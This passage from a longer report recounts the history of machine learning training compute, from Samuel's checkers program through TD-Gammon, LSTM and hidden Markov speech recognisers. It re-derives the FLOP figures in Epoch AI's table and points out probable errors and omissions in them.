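The first row is too narrow because it leaves out the look-ahead. Alpha needed the look-ahead to adjust anything, just as a neural network must produce an output before it can correct its weights. The remaining rows differ by a factor of 14, and the table's figure is within a factor of about four of both the lowest and the highest, which is a good estimate for a program from 1959.

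Epoch AI wrongly names the entry "Samuel Neural Checkers"; the program had no neural network. Samuel began his paper by distinguishing two approaches to machine learning. The first, which he called the "Neural-Net Approach", trained a randomly connected network by reward and punishment. The second was to organise a program in advance to learn only certain specific things. He judged the second much more efficient and used it. Epoch AI's name may come from his program's weighted sum, which resembles the sum inside a single unit of a neural network.

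### The run that is not in the table

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel reported a larger learning run, which is not in Epoch AI's table. He had concluded that a weighted sum of features was too simple, because the value of one feature often depends on another, and he replaced it with "signature tables". The program reduced each measurement of the board to a few levels, such as "ahead", "equal" or "behind", and grouped related measurements. It then looked up each group's combination of levels in a table of learned values. The results were the inputs to a second set of tables, whose results were the inputs to a final table that produced the score.

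He also stopped relying on self-play and instead used recorded games between strong players, which had to be punched on cards and copied to tape. They supplied about 250,000 positions. For each position, the program compared the book move with the alternatives. Every combination in the tables had two counters, A and D. If there were n alternatives, the program added n to A for each combination the book move produced. For each alternative, it added 1 to D for each combination that move produced. The learned value of a combination was (A - D) ÷ (A + D), which ranges from -1 to +1.

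Learning from book moves was much faster than learning from play. Because it hardly needed to look ahead, the program could consider 300 to 600 book moves a minute, compared with about one move a minute in an actual game. Its agreement with the book, on a measure where +1 would be perfect, levelled off at 0.48 after about 175,000 moves. The old weighted sum, tested on the same moves, had levelled off at 0.26 after about 50,000.

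Each run took about ten hours, presumably on the IBM 7094 that Samuel used for the project. The 7094's memory cycle was about six times as fast as the 704's. If its arithmetic was faster by the same factor, the method that gives 4.3 × 10^8 FLOP for the 1959 program gives about 2.6 × 10^9 for this one, more than any system in the table before 1987. But the learning consisted almost entirely of adding to counters. With about six possible moves per position and 13 tables to update for each move, 184,000 positions require about 1.4 × 10^7 additions. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 190, a larger gap than for the 1959 program.

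Samuel's search methods also increased what a given amount of computing could achieve, an improvement that FLOP counts do not measure. By 1967 he was using alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. He calculated that if the program examined moves in the ideal order, it could look ten moves ahead by searching 66,000 positions in about five minutes. Without pruning, the same depth would take about 10^9 positions and more than 1,000 hours. Real savings were smaller, but he still estimated them at a factor of a thousand or more.

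### The smaller systems of the 1960s and 1970s

Epoch AI's table has 12 systems from these two decades, of which seven have a compute figure.

| Date | System | Organisation | What it learned | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1960 | Perceptron (1960) | Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory | To classify simple patterns | 7.2 × 10^8 |
| June 1960 | ADALINE | Stanford | To classify patterns of 16 points | 6.6 × 10^3 |
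| June 1962 | Linear Decision Functions | Bell Laboratories | To read hand-printed characters | 1.6 × 10^6 |
| January 1963 | Print Recognition Logic | IBM | To read print in several typefaces | 2.2 × 10^7 |
| October 1965 | Heuristic Reinforcement Learning | Purdue | To control a simulated system | 1.1 × 10^6 |
| November 1966 | LTE speaker verification system | IBM | To check a speaker's identity | 1.1 × 10^8 |
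| September 1975 | Cognitron | NHK | To tell patterns apart without labels | 5.2 × 10^6 |

(For the Cognitron, Epoch AI gives the organisation as "Biological Cybernetics", which is the journal that published it. Its inventor, Kunihiko Fukushima, worked at the laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK.)

Most of these totals are small even for their time. The Bell Laboratories system represents each character on a 12 by 12 grid and classifies it with weighted sums of the 144 squares. Each sum takes 288 FLOP, so the total training compute equals about 5,600 sums. A 704 running at full speed could have done that in a little over two minutes. The Purdue system would have needed even less time. The capacity of the largest computers did not limit work of this kind, and its compute figures reflect the size of the problem more than the state of hardware.

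There are no training compute figures for systems from between November 1966 and September 1975. Systems without a figure include BOXES, a 1968 program from Edinburgh that learned to balance a pole, and MADALINE I, which combined several ADALINEs.

### The Neocognitron

The Cognitron learned without labelled examples. When it processed a pattern, the units that responded more strongly than their neighbours strengthened their connections to whichever inputs were active, and so came to specialise. But it could not recognise a familiar pattern that had shifted position.

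Fukushima's Neocognitron, published in 1980, used a design that convolutional networks later shared. It had planes of units that all detected the same feature, each in a different part of the image. Each layer of these units fed into another layer that responded if the feature was present anywhere in a small area, which made the feature's exact position less important. In a learning step, the simulation selected the most active units, strengthened their connections to the active inputs, and copied the new weights to every other unit in the same plane.

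Fukushima simulated the network on a digital computer, with images of 16 by 16 points, and trained it on the digits 0 to 4, showing each one 20 times. His network had about 1.2 million connections. Around 920,000 of them led to the second feature-detecting layer, which had 1,536 units with 600 inputs each. Operation counting gives:

1.2 million × 2 × 100 presentations ≈ 2.4 × 10^8 FLOP

Epoch AI's figure is 2.7 × 10^8, close enough to suggest that the estimator used this method and included some of the connections left out here. The network had no backward pass, so the factor of 3 for backpropagation does not apply. A learning step changed the weights of only a few units and copied the result, which added little to the total.

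### Learning to balance a pole

In 1983 Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, published a system that learned to balance a pole hinged to a cart, the task that BOXES had tackled in 1968. The cart and pole were simulated. Every fiftieth of a second, the program pushed the cart left or right. Its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of the track.

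Learning this task is difficult because the mistake that causes a fall may come many pushes earlier. The system handled this with two adaptive elements. The associative search element (ASE) chose the direction of each push. The adaptive critic element (ACE) learned to predict how close the system was to failure, and after each push it compared its new prediction with the previous one. A worse prediction counted as a small punishment for recent pushes, so the ASE could learn without waiting for the pole to fall. Samuel's Alpha had adjusted its weights on the same principle, by comparing successive scores for the board.

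Barto and his colleagues divided the possible states of the cart and pole into 162 boxes, and each element had one weight per box, which makes 324 weights. They ended a run after 100 falls or about 500,000 time steps, whichever came first. At two operations per weight per step, a run of the maximum length comes to:

324 × 2 × 500,000 ≈ 3.2 × 10^8 FLOP

The result matches Epoch AI's figure, which is therefore probably for the longest run the experimenters allowed. The count overstates the work by including products that a sensible program would skip. The system was in only one box at a time, so 161 of the 162 products in each element's sum were zero. The count also understates the work by leaving out the operations both elements needed to update a fading record of recently visited boxes, which they used to assign credit or blame to the weights. Taken at face value, the figure is less than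 half that of Rosenblatt's simulations 23 years earlier, and its 500,000 steps represent less than three hours of simulated balancing.

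## Neural networks trained by backpropagation, 1986 to 1998

In the 1983 pole-balancing system, all but one of the 162 products in each sum were zero. Training by backpropagation instead uses every weight in the network to produce an output, then does more arithmetic to correct each weight. It repeats both steps for each example, usually over dozens or thousands of passes through the training set.

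Training usually takes six operations per weight for each example shown, so total compute is proportional to the number of weights times the number of examples.

Weights that come directly from the inputs need only four operations each, instead of the standard six, because no error has to be computed for the inputs. Most weights in most networks of this period were of this kind, since a typical network had a large input layer, a single small "hidden" layer between input and output, and a few output units. For such a network, the standard count can be too high by almost half.

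### The experiments of 1986

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known with a short paper in *Nature* in October 1986. Others had derived the method earlier, but the paper showed that hidden units could learn useful features of a problem by themselves.

"Learning representations by back-propagating errors" (1986) describes a network with six inputs and two hidden units that learned to tell whether a row of six on-off values was symmetrical. Training took 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows. The network had 17 weights, so training used about 9 × 10^6 FLOP.

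A larger network learned the family trees of 24 people. Given a person and a relationship, such as "aunt", it had to name the relative. It had 36 inputs, three hidden layers with 30 units in all, and 24 outputs, which makes 630 weights, including an adjustable threshold for each unit. Rumelhart and his colleagues trained it on 100 facts for 1,500 passes:

630 × 6 × 100 × 1,500 ≈ 5.7 × 10^8 FLOP

Epoch AI's figure for the paper is 6.7 × 10^8, about 18% more. The table also has an August 1986 entry of 3.9 × 10^8, which seems to be for Hinton's separate account of the same family-tree network. If so, estimates of one small experiment can differ by a factor of about 1.7.

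Both figures are below the 7.2 × 10^8 FLOP listed for Rosenblatt's 1960 perceptron simulations. No system in the table exceeds that figure until June 1987.

### NETtalk

NETtalk learned to convert written English into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes the program, which moved a window of seven letters along the text and predicted the sound of the middle letter. Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. These 203 inputs fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 outputs. Twenty-one of the outputs represented how the mouth forms the sound, and five marked stress and syllable boundaries. The network had 18,629 weights, including thresholds.

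The training text for one version was a transcript of 1,024 words spoken by a child in first grade. After 50 passes, the network chose the correct phoneme 95% of the time. At about five letters per word, 50 passes come to roughly 250,000 letters, each of which is one example:

18,629 × 6 × 250,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10^10 FLOP

This matches Epoch AI's figure. The average word length is an assumption, but the running time supports the result. Sejnowski and Rosenberg report that a network of 10,000 weights processed about two letters per second on a VAX-11/780 minicomputer. At that rate per weight, NETtalk would process about one letter per second and finish training in 2.7 days, which fits their description of the training as taking "a few days". This check uses the measured speed of their own program, so it doesn't require a guess about utilisation.

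Allowing for the weights that need only four operations would reduce the total to 2.0 × 10^10. That figure still includes many multiplications by zero, since only seven of the 203 inputs were on at any time. A program that skipped them could have done much less arithmetic.

NETtalk used about 40 times as much compute as the *Nature* experiments eight months earlier. Faster computers cannot explain the increase, because the VAX-11/780 went on sale in 1977 and researchers could have trained NETtalk on it a decade before they did. Before backpropagation, they lacked a method that could make use of several days of computing.

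Once researchers had backpropagation, computing speed became a constraint. Sejnowski and Rosenberg chose a seven-letter window partly because they could explore only small networks. Widening it to 11 letters raised accuracy from 95% to 97.5% after 55 passes through the training data. On the 1,000 most common words in a dictionary, accuracy levelled off at 82% with no hidden units and reached 98% with 120.

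The table's second NETtalk entry, for the dictionary, also lists 2.8 × 10^10 FLOP. That is about right for 50 passes through the 1,000 common words, but Sejnowski and Rosenberg also trained on the full dictionary of 20,012 words. Their longest reported run trained a network with two hidden layers of 80 units for 55 passes through the common words and then 11 through the whole dictionary, reaching 91% accuracy. If the dictionary's words averaged seven letters, this run took about 2.7 × 10^11 FLOP, ten times the listed figure.

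### ALVINN and the Warp computer

At Carnegie Mellon University, Dean Pomerleau developed ALVINN, a network that steered a van called the Navlab. The van carried a video camera, a laser rangefinder and a parallel computer called the Warp. The Warp had ten processors in a row, each with a peak speed of 10 million FLOP per second, and a complete system cost about $350,000.

In *Neural Network Simulation at Warp Speed*, Pomerleau, Gusciora and colleagues (1988) tried two ways of dividing backpropagation among ten processors. They first gave each processor a tenth of the network's units, but the network then had to fit in the processors' memories, and fetching the weights from memory slowed the arithmetic. They then had nine of the processors each do the whole task on its own ten examples. The weights moved from a larger memory down the row of processors, and each processor used a weight for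 all ten of its examples before passing it on. The tenth processor added up the corrections and updated the weights.

As a result, the program changed the weights once per 90 examples instead of after every few. Pomerleau and colleagues argued that using slightly outdated weights does little harm because each correction is usually small compared with the weight itself.

The Warp took 0.82 milliseconds per letter to run a version of NETtalk with 60 hidden units and 13,826 connections, compared with 275 milliseconds for the Ridge 32, the computer on which Sejnowski and Rosenberg had originally run NETtalk. Processing 250,000 letters would take about 19 hours on the Ridge and less than three and a half minutes on the Warp.

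At six operations per connection, the Warp would have been doing 101 million FLOP per second, slightly more than its peak. Counting only four operations for each weight from the inputs resolves the contradiction and gives a speed of about 71 million FLOP per second, or about 70% of the peak. This utilisation was very high for the time (LeNet-5's was about 3%), and Pomerleau and colleagues achieved it by designing the program to suit the machine.

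The road-following networks got smaller over time. The first column of the table below shows an early network from the Warp report. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* and his later *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describe the networks in the other columns.

| | Early road network, March 1988 | ALVINN, 1988 | ALVINN, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1,125 | 1,217 | 960 |
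| Hidden units | 84 | 29 | 5 |
| Outputs | 126 | 46 | 30 |
| Connections | 105,084 | 36,627 | 4,950 |
| Examples shown, counting repeats | 2,000,000 | 48,000 | 10,000 |
| Machine | Warp | Warp | Sun-4 workstation |
| Training time | 3.5 hours | 45 minutes | 5 minutes |
| FLOP, at six per connection | 1.3 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^10 | 3.0 × 10^8 |

The Warp helped most in training the early network, which made 40 passes through about 50,000 simulated road images. The same training would have taken seven weeks at the Ridge's speed.

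The road network's 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP was about 30 times above the trend for early 1988. The growth line fitted by Sevilla and colleagues runs from 3 × 10^4 FLOP in 1952 to 2 × 10^14 in 2010, and passes through about 4 × 10^10 in early 1988. Epoch AI's table includes neither the road network nor ALVINN. If the zip-code network's figure were corrected, the road network would exceed every system in the table before 1992.

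The 1988 ALVINN was trained with 40 passes through 1,200 simulated images. On new simulated images, it chose a steering direction within two units of the correct one (out of 45 units) about 90% of the time. It also drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

ALVINN's training compute is uncertain because counting operations gives a much lower figure than multiplying the Warp's speed by the training time. At the Warp's measured speed of 17 million connections per second, 40 passes should have taken less than two minutes. Pomerleau's 1988 paper says training took half an hour, and his later paper says 45 minutes. If the Warp ran at full speed for 45 minutes, it did 2.8 × 10^11 FLOP, 26 times the figure from counting operations. The Warp may have spent most of that time waiting for data, or the training may have included more passes than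 the paper describes.

By 1990 Pomerleau was training the network on camera images and steering recorded as a person drove, instead of on simulated images, which had taken about six hours to generate on a Sun-4. For each camera image, the program made 14 extra copies, shifted and rotated as if the van had strayed from its course, and calculated the steering needed to recover. It put these 15 examples into a set of 200, replacing 15 older ones, and made one training pass through the set. The network learned to drive in about 50 of these cycles.

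The 1990 network could drive at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, while its predecessor had reached 3.5. Training it took about 1/35 of the counted compute used for the 1988 version, and less than 1/4,000 of that used for the early road network. Pomerleau had found that five hidden units and one sensor were enough for each type of road. By then, three Sun-4s had replaced the Warp in the van.

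### How TD-Gammon learned

TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself. Gerald Tesauro of IBM had already worked on networks that learned the game from people. Tesauro and Sejnowski (1987), in *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, trained a network on positions that a human expert had scored. A later program, Neurogammon, learned from recorded expert games and won the backgammon tournament at the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

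Backgammon was a good subject for machine learning because it is hard to play by search alone, so a program has to judge positions well without looking far ahead. Each turn has 21 possible dice rolls and about 20 legal moves for each roll, so the number of positions grows several hundredfold with every turn a program searches.

TD-Gammon's network took a board position as input and predicted the outcome of the game. It had four outputs, for an ordinary or a double-value win by either side. As in pole balancing, the result arrives long after many of the moves that led to it. Temporal-difference learning deals with this by treating each prediction as a provisional answer for the ones before it, much as Samuel's checkers program and the pole-balancing system had done. In TD-Gammon, a game went as follows:

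1. The program rolled the dice, and the network scored every position that a legal move could produce.
2. The program chose the position with the best expected result for the player whose turn it was.
3. It compared the network's prediction for the new position with the prediction for the previous one.
4. It adjusted the weights to bring the earlier predictions closer to the new one.
5. At the end of the game, it used the actual result in place of a new prediction.

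Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, gives the rule for the fourth step, which Richard Sutton had published in 1988:

change in weights = α × (Y(t+1) - Y(t)) × [g(t) + λ g(t-1) + λ² g(t-2) + ...]

Y(t) is the prediction at turn t. Backpropagation calculates the gradient g(t), which measures how much a small change in each weight would have changed that prediction. The constant α sets the size of the adjustments, and λ sets how quickly the credit fades for earlier positions. Tesauro used 0.1 for α and 0.7 for λ.

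Suppose the network gives White a 60% chance of winning, and 70% after the next move. The difference is +0.1, so the program raises its estimate for the earlier position. It also raises its estimates for the positions before that, with the adjustment scaled by 0.7 for the preceding one, 0.49 for the one before, and so on. To update the sum in brackets at each turn, the program multiplies the old sum by λ and adds the new gradient, so the computation per turn does not depend on how long the game has lasted.

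The network started with random weights, so it made random moves. Its first games could last hundreds or thousands of turns, compared with 50 to 60 for human players. But every game eventually ended, partly because pieces move backwards only when an opponent hits them, so the program always received a result to learn from.

### Self-play and labelled data

Tesauro trained networks of the same design by self-play and on a human expert's move choices to compare the two methods. The expert data included more than 15,000 positions for the main phase of the game. The self-play networks started with no knowledge of strategy, and their inputs described only where the pieces were.

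The largest self-play network had 198 inputs and 40 hidden units and trained for 200,000 games. At 55 turns per game, it learned from about 11 million positions, more than 700 times as many as the expert had labelled. It won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program, while the best expert-trained network won 59.4%. The self-play network also won 55% of 10,000 games against the expert-trained network. It matched Neurogammon, even though Neurogammon's inputs included features Tesauro designed by hand.

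The amount of labelled data limits how much compute is useful. More passes and more hidden units help at first, but eventually the network learns the peculiarities of the examples and plays no better on new positions. Tesauro saw this in a simpler experiment on the end of the game. With about 1,700 labelled positions, the expert-trained networks stopped improving as he added hidden units. The self-play networks kept improving at every size he tried, because the program generated new positions for as long as it ran.

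With self-play, producing more examples requires almost nothing but computer time. Tesauro found that the number of games a network needed was roughly proportional to its number of weights. The time per game was also roughly proportional to the number of weights, so total computing time grew roughly with the square of that number. The smallest network took several hours to train on an IBM RS/6000 workstation, and the largest took two weeks.

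He suggested that this scaling might follow from the information in each game's result, which is one bit, or two if it includes whether the win was double. A network with several thousand weights, each needing four to eight bits of precision, should therefore require tens of thousands of games. The largest network took 200,000, so the argument gives only a rough estimate.

Epoch AI's table also lists a network from October 1992 that predicted how cancer drugs work. Its training took 5.3 × 10^7 FLOP, about 340,000 times less than the figure for TD-Gammon. The network could learn only from drugs whose mechanism researchers already knew, and a program could not generate more of these examples.

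Self-play requires a program that can simulate the task with little compute, which is easy for a board game but not for a financial market. The games must also be varied. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, credits the dice with forcing the network into a wide range of positions. In games without dice, such as checkers and Go, self-play programs had sometimes settled into narrow, poor strategies that worked when they played themselves.

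### How strong TD-Gammon became

Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the inputs and trained for longer. Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning lists the hidden units and training games for each numbered version. The table compares their training compute with that of the 1992 network, assuming that compute is proportional to hidden units multiplied by games. This slightly understates the compute of the numbered versions because they had more inputs.

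| Network | Hidden units | Training games | Relative compute | Result against leading players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 network, no features | 40 | 200,000 | 1 | None reported |
| Version 1.0 | 80 | 300,000 | 3 | Lost by 13 points over 51 games |
| Version 2.0 | 40 | 800,000 | 4 | Lost by 7 points over 38 games |
| Version 2.1 | 80 | 1,500,000 | 15 | Lost by 1 point over 40 games |

Version 1.0 lost about a quarter of a point per game, and version 2.1 was almost even with Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Because the game uses dice, a few dozen games alone are too few to establish how strong the program was. Robertie also analysed its play and judged it to be within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. Kit Woolsey, another leading player, thought it evaluated positions far better than he did.

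TD-Gammon also changed how people play backgammon. For about 30 years, experts had played certain opening rolls by "slotting", exposing a piece for a chance at a strong position. The program rated moving one of the rear pieces more highly. Tesauro reports that slotting had virtually disappeared from tournaments by 1995.

Part of the improvement came from looking further ahead when choosing a move, which the program did from version 2.0 onwards. This uses compute during play, so it does not count as training compute.

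### Which TD-Gammon the figure describes

Epoch AI lists TD-Gammon's training compute as 1.8 × 10^13 FLOP and dates the system to May 1992, when Tesauro's first article appeared. OpenAI's chart labels its point "TD-Gammon v2.1", the version trained on 1.5 million games. The figure could be for either version, so the operations for both are worth counting.

The count depends on whether it includes choosing moves. Learning takes about six operations per weight per turn. Scoring 20 legal moves takes another 40, since each needs a forward pass. The games exist only to train the network, so the fuller count is the better measure. These estimates assume 55 turns per game and, for version 2.1, leave out the extra inputs:

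| | Learning only | Learning and choosing moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 network | 5.3 × 10^11 | 4.1 × 10^12 |
| Version 2.1 | 8.0 × 10^12 | 6.1 × 10^13 |

The listed figure is more than four times the fuller count for the 1992 network, but lies between the two counts for version 2.1. It could also have been calculated from the 1992 network's running time. Over two weeks, 1.8 × 10^13 FLOP averages 15 million FLOP per second. Early RS/6000 models peaked at roughly 40 to 60 million, so utilisation would have been at least 25%, which is possible but high for research code of the time.

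The figure therefore fits version 2.1 better, and the entry probably combines that version's compute with the earlier network's date. TD-Gammon is an outlier with either date, about 90 times above the trend line fitted by Sevilla and colleagues if dated to 1992 and about 30 times above it if dated to 1995.

### LSTM

In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network design for sequences such as text or speech. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and feeds its earlier state back in as an input. Training passes the error backwards through these steps, and in ordinary recurrent networks the error usually shrinks at each step until it is too small to be useful. LSTM adds memory cells that preserve the error over many steps, and "gates", units that learn when to write to a cell and when to read from it.

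A recurrent network uses its weights at every step, so a sequence of 100 steps takes about as much compute as 100 separate examples. The experiments in the 1997 paper used artificial sequences that a program could generate without limit, so, as with TD-Gammon, no one had to label data.

Epoch AI's figure for LSTM is 3.2 × 10^13 FLOP, the highest in the table up to that date. It is hard to reconcile with the paper. In one experiment, the network read 101 symbols and had to predict the last from the first. It had 10,504 weights and needed an average of 5,040 sequences:

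10,504 × 6 × 101 × 5,040 ≈ 3.2 × 10^10 FLOP

The result has the same digits as the table's figure but is a thousand times smaller. Someone may have read 5,040 sequences as 5,040 thousand, or got the exponent wrong. The match could be a coincidence, since the paper reports many experiments, but none of them seems large enough to explain the table's figure. One of the most demanding used about 6,000 weights and 49,000 sequences of roughly 1,000 steps, which comes to 1.8 × 10^12 FLOP.

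If 3.2 × 10^10 is correct, training LSTM took about as much compute as training NETtalk ten years earlier. Even the more demanding experiment took less compute than training LeNet-5, which AT&T's researchers published a year later.

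## Statistical speech and language models

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed LSTM for sequences such as speech, but most speech recognisers of the 1990s used hidden Markov models instead of neural networks. Researchers at IBM and Carnegie Mellon University had developed this approach since the 1970s, and it later reached the public in dictation software. Such a recogniser has two parts. The acoustic model, trained on recordings, estimates how well the sound fits each word. The language model, trained on text, estimates how likely the words are to follow one another.

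Both parts learned mainly by counting. Counting can process a very large amount of data with very little arithmetic, so the training compute is harder to estimate than a neural network's and much easier to overstate.

### How a hidden Markov recogniser learns

The recogniser cuts a recording into short frames, usually 100 per second, and reduces each one to a list of numbers describing its sound, typically 39 in the early 2000s. The model represents each basic sound as a chain of states, typically three, for its beginning, middle and end. The states are "hidden" because the recording doesn't show which of them produced a given frame.

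Each state has a mixture of Gaussians that describes the frames it tends to produce. A Gaussian is a bell-shaped distribution, here with a mean and a variance for each of the 39 numbers. A single Gaussian would be too crude because the same vowel differs from speaker to speaker. Sounds also vary with their neighbours, so a large recogniser has thousands of states for the same few dozen sounds in different contexts.

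The training data consists of recordings with transcripts. A transcript gives the order of the words but not the frames where each sound starts and ends. If the program knew which frames belonged to each state, it could find the means by simple averaging, and if it knew the means, it could work out which frames belonged where. The Baum-Welch procedure starts from a rough guess and alternates between the two:

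1. For each recording, the program strings together the states for the words in the transcript.
2. It calculates how well the Gaussians of those states fit each frame.
3. It works through the recording once forwards and once backwards to find the probability that each state produced each frame. A frame near a boundary might be 70% likely to belong to one state and 30% to the next.
4. For each Gaussian, it adds up these probabilities, and also the frames and their squares, weighted by the probabilities.
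5. After the last recording, it uses the totals to calculate new means and variances.

The new mean, for example, is a weighted average:

new mean = sum of (probability × frame) ÷ sum of probabilities

The program then aligns all the recordings again with the new values, and repeats the cycle until the improvement becomes small. IBM trained its statistical translation models of the early 1990s with a similar cycle, but aligned the words of a sentence with the words of its translation. Epoch AI's table lists two of these models but gives no compute figure for either.

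### The cost of one training run

Most of the arithmetic is in steps 2 and 4, so the total is roughly:

training compute = frames × states considered × Gaussians per state × dimensions × operations per dimension × passes

Comparing a frame with a Gaussian takes four operations for each of the 39 dimensions: subtracting the mean, squaring the result, multiplying by a stored factor for the variance, and adding to a running sum. Adding the frame and its square to the weighted totals takes about four more per dimension.

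The number of states considered at each frame is the hardest input to estimate, because papers rarely report it. The program has the transcript during training, so it needs to consider only the few states that could plausibly be active.

Cambridge University's recogniser for telephone conversations is documented well enough to estimate its training compute. *Training LVCSR Systems on Thousands of Hours of Data* (Evermann, Chan et al., 2005), where LVCSR stands for large-vocabulary conversational speech recognition, reports an increase in training speech from 360 to 2,200 hours. Cambridge slides titled *Progress in English CTS Transcription* (2005) give the exact amount as 2,180 hours. The best guide to the model's size is the group's slightly earlier work. *Ongoing Experiments with Fisher Data* (Chan et al., 2003) used 6,200 states with 28 Gaussians each, and *Experiments with Fisher Data*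 (Evermann et al., 2004) used about 6,000 states, also with 28 Gaussians each.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | 7.8 × 10^8 | 2,180 hours at 100 frames per second |
| States considered per frame | 10 | Assumption |
| Gaussians per state | 28 | Cambridge models of 2003 and 2004 |
| Dimensions | 39 | Usual number at the time |
| Operations per dimension | 8 | Four to compare, four to add up |
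| Passes | 20 | Assumption |
| Training compute | 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP | Product of the above |

This figure is the report's own estimate and could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The number of passes is uncertain because such recognisers usually start with one Gaussian per state and add more as training proceeds, so the early passes take less compute. The 20 passes in the table are at full size. Cambridge also tried other model sizes once it had the larger training set.

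Treating the recogniser like a neural network, and assuming that every frame involved all 6,000 states, would give an estimate of 8 × 10^17 FLOP. That is 600 times as much, and more than AlexNet used in 2012.

### Discriminative training

The Baum-Welch estimate covers only the first stage of training. Baum-Welch makes the correct transcript as likely as possible but ignores wrong transcripts that might fit the recording even better. From about 2000, the leading groups added a second stage, discriminative training, which adjusts the Gaussians to favour the correct words over the alternatives. On the same 360 hours of speech, Evermann et al. found that it cut the share of words the recogniser got wrong from 31.7% to 27.3%. Replacing those 360 hours with 400 newly collected ones lowered the error rate by only about one more percentage point.

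Discriminative training takes much more computation because the program has to consider every sequence of words that the recording might contain, as it does when recognising new speech. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) reports that one pass through 2,000 hours of speech took slightly over 80 days of processor time, or about an hour of computing per hour of speech. EARS was the 2002 to 2004 speech programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency.

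IBM quotes other speeds for a 3 GHz Pentium 4, which peaks at about 12 billion FLOP per second. If the training ran on the same chip, one discriminative pass took 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP at the 17% utilisation that OpenAI assumes for ordinary processors, or 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP at the 3% that LeNet-5 seems to have achieved. Either figure is probably more than the total for all 20 Baum-Welch passes in the Cambridge estimate.

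Counting operations would not give a reliable estimate, because IBM's program skipped most of them. Its model had 143,000 Gaussians that also described how the 39 numbers in a frame vary together, and comparing one of them with a frame takes about 1,700 operations. Comparing all of them with 100 frames per second would take 2.4 × 10^10 FLOP per second, twice the Pentium's peak. The program kept up by arranging the Gaussians in a hierarchy, so that it could rule out whole groups at once, and by abandoning a comparison as soon as the partial sum showed a poor fit.

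The amount of speech also grew quickly. In *Large Scale MMIE Training for Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition*, Woodland and Povey (2000) trained discriminatively on up to 265 hours of speech and knew of no larger application of the technique. By 2005 Cambridge had about eight times as much speech, while doubling every two years would have produced less than a sixfold increase. Most of the increase came in one step, when the EARS programme paid volunteers to talk to one another by telephone about set topics. The recognisers had been short of transcribed speech, and the computing used to train them grew when more became available.

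According to Chen and colleagues, the additional speech and their better techniques together cut the error rate on one test from 20.4%, for the best system of 2003, to 16.1%.

### What the speech data leaves out

Epoch AI's table contains no hidden Markov speech recognisers from IBM or Carnegie Mellon. It omits SPHINX, the Carnegie Mellon program that showed in the late 1980s that a computer could recognise continuous speech from speakers it had not trained on, as well as the Cambridge and IBM systems of the 2000s. The speech recognisers it lists from before 2010 are neural networks, and only two have compute figures: a 1988 McGill University network (3.0 × 10^8 FLOP) and a 1989 University of Washington vowel classifier (7.5 × 10^9 FLOP). The next speech recogniser with a figure is a Google system from December 2012.

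OpenAI's chart includes two speech systems from the period, labelled "RNN for Speech" and "BiLSTM for Speech", both of which are recurrent networks. The compute record therefore covers a minority approach and omits the one that most laboratories and companies used for some 30 years.

Epoch AI's rules do not require the gap in its coverage of hidden Markov models. These models learn from data, and Epoch AI includes other statistical methods, such as support vector machines and the IBM translation models. The gap probably exists because the compilers relied on textbooks and reviews, which tend to trace the history of today's neural networks.

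The omission matters for the trend because the missing systems used so much compute. The line fitted by Sevilla and colleagues passes through about 3 × 10^13 FLOP in early 2005. The Cambridge estimate is some 45 times higher, and a single IBM pass is perhaps 90 to 500 times higher. With a few such passes, IBM's recogniser may have used more compute than anything the table lists before 2007. Government evaluations compared these systems with their competitors every year, so their developers had good reason to use as much computing as they could get. A pass of 80 processor-days would have been impractical on a single machine.

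### Counting words

The language models in these recognisers were usually n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it. An n-gram is a sequence of n words. To estimate the probability that "tea" follows "strong", the program counts how often "strong" and "strong tea" occur in a large collection of text. If "strong" occurs 10,000 times and "strong tea" 50 times, the estimate is 50 ÷ 10,000, or 0.5%. To train the model, the program goes through the text once, adding to the counts.

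Longer n-grams capture more context but are rarer, and any collection of text lacks most of the sequences that people might use. A model that gave these a probability of zero would reject good sentences. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2008), a patent application by Google researchers, describes the usual remedy, called backoff. If the text doesn't contain a five-word sequence, the model drops the first word and looks up the remaining four, with a penalty, and repeats this until it finds a sequence that the text contains.

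Kneser-Ney smoothing, the most popular way of setting the penalties, also changes the counts for the shorter n-grams. It counts how many different words occur before a sequence instead of how often the sequence occurs. "Francisco" is a common word, but it nearly always follows "San", so it is a poor guess after any other word. These adjustments require the program to sort the n-grams several times in different orders and make sure the probabilities add up to one.

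### Bengio's neural language models

An n-gram model treats all words as unrelated, so training on "a glass of lemonade" doesn't help it predict "a cup of cordial". In 2000, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the University of Montreal published a neural network that could generalise between similar words. It represents each word by a vector, a list of numbers that the network learns along with its other weights. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. *Training Neural Network Language Models On Very Large Corpora* (Schwenk and Gauvain, 2005) describes this as overcoming sparse data by working in a continuous space.

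The network's drawback is that it needs a lot of computation. To produce probabilities, it must score every word in the vocabulary, and training repeats this for each word of the text.

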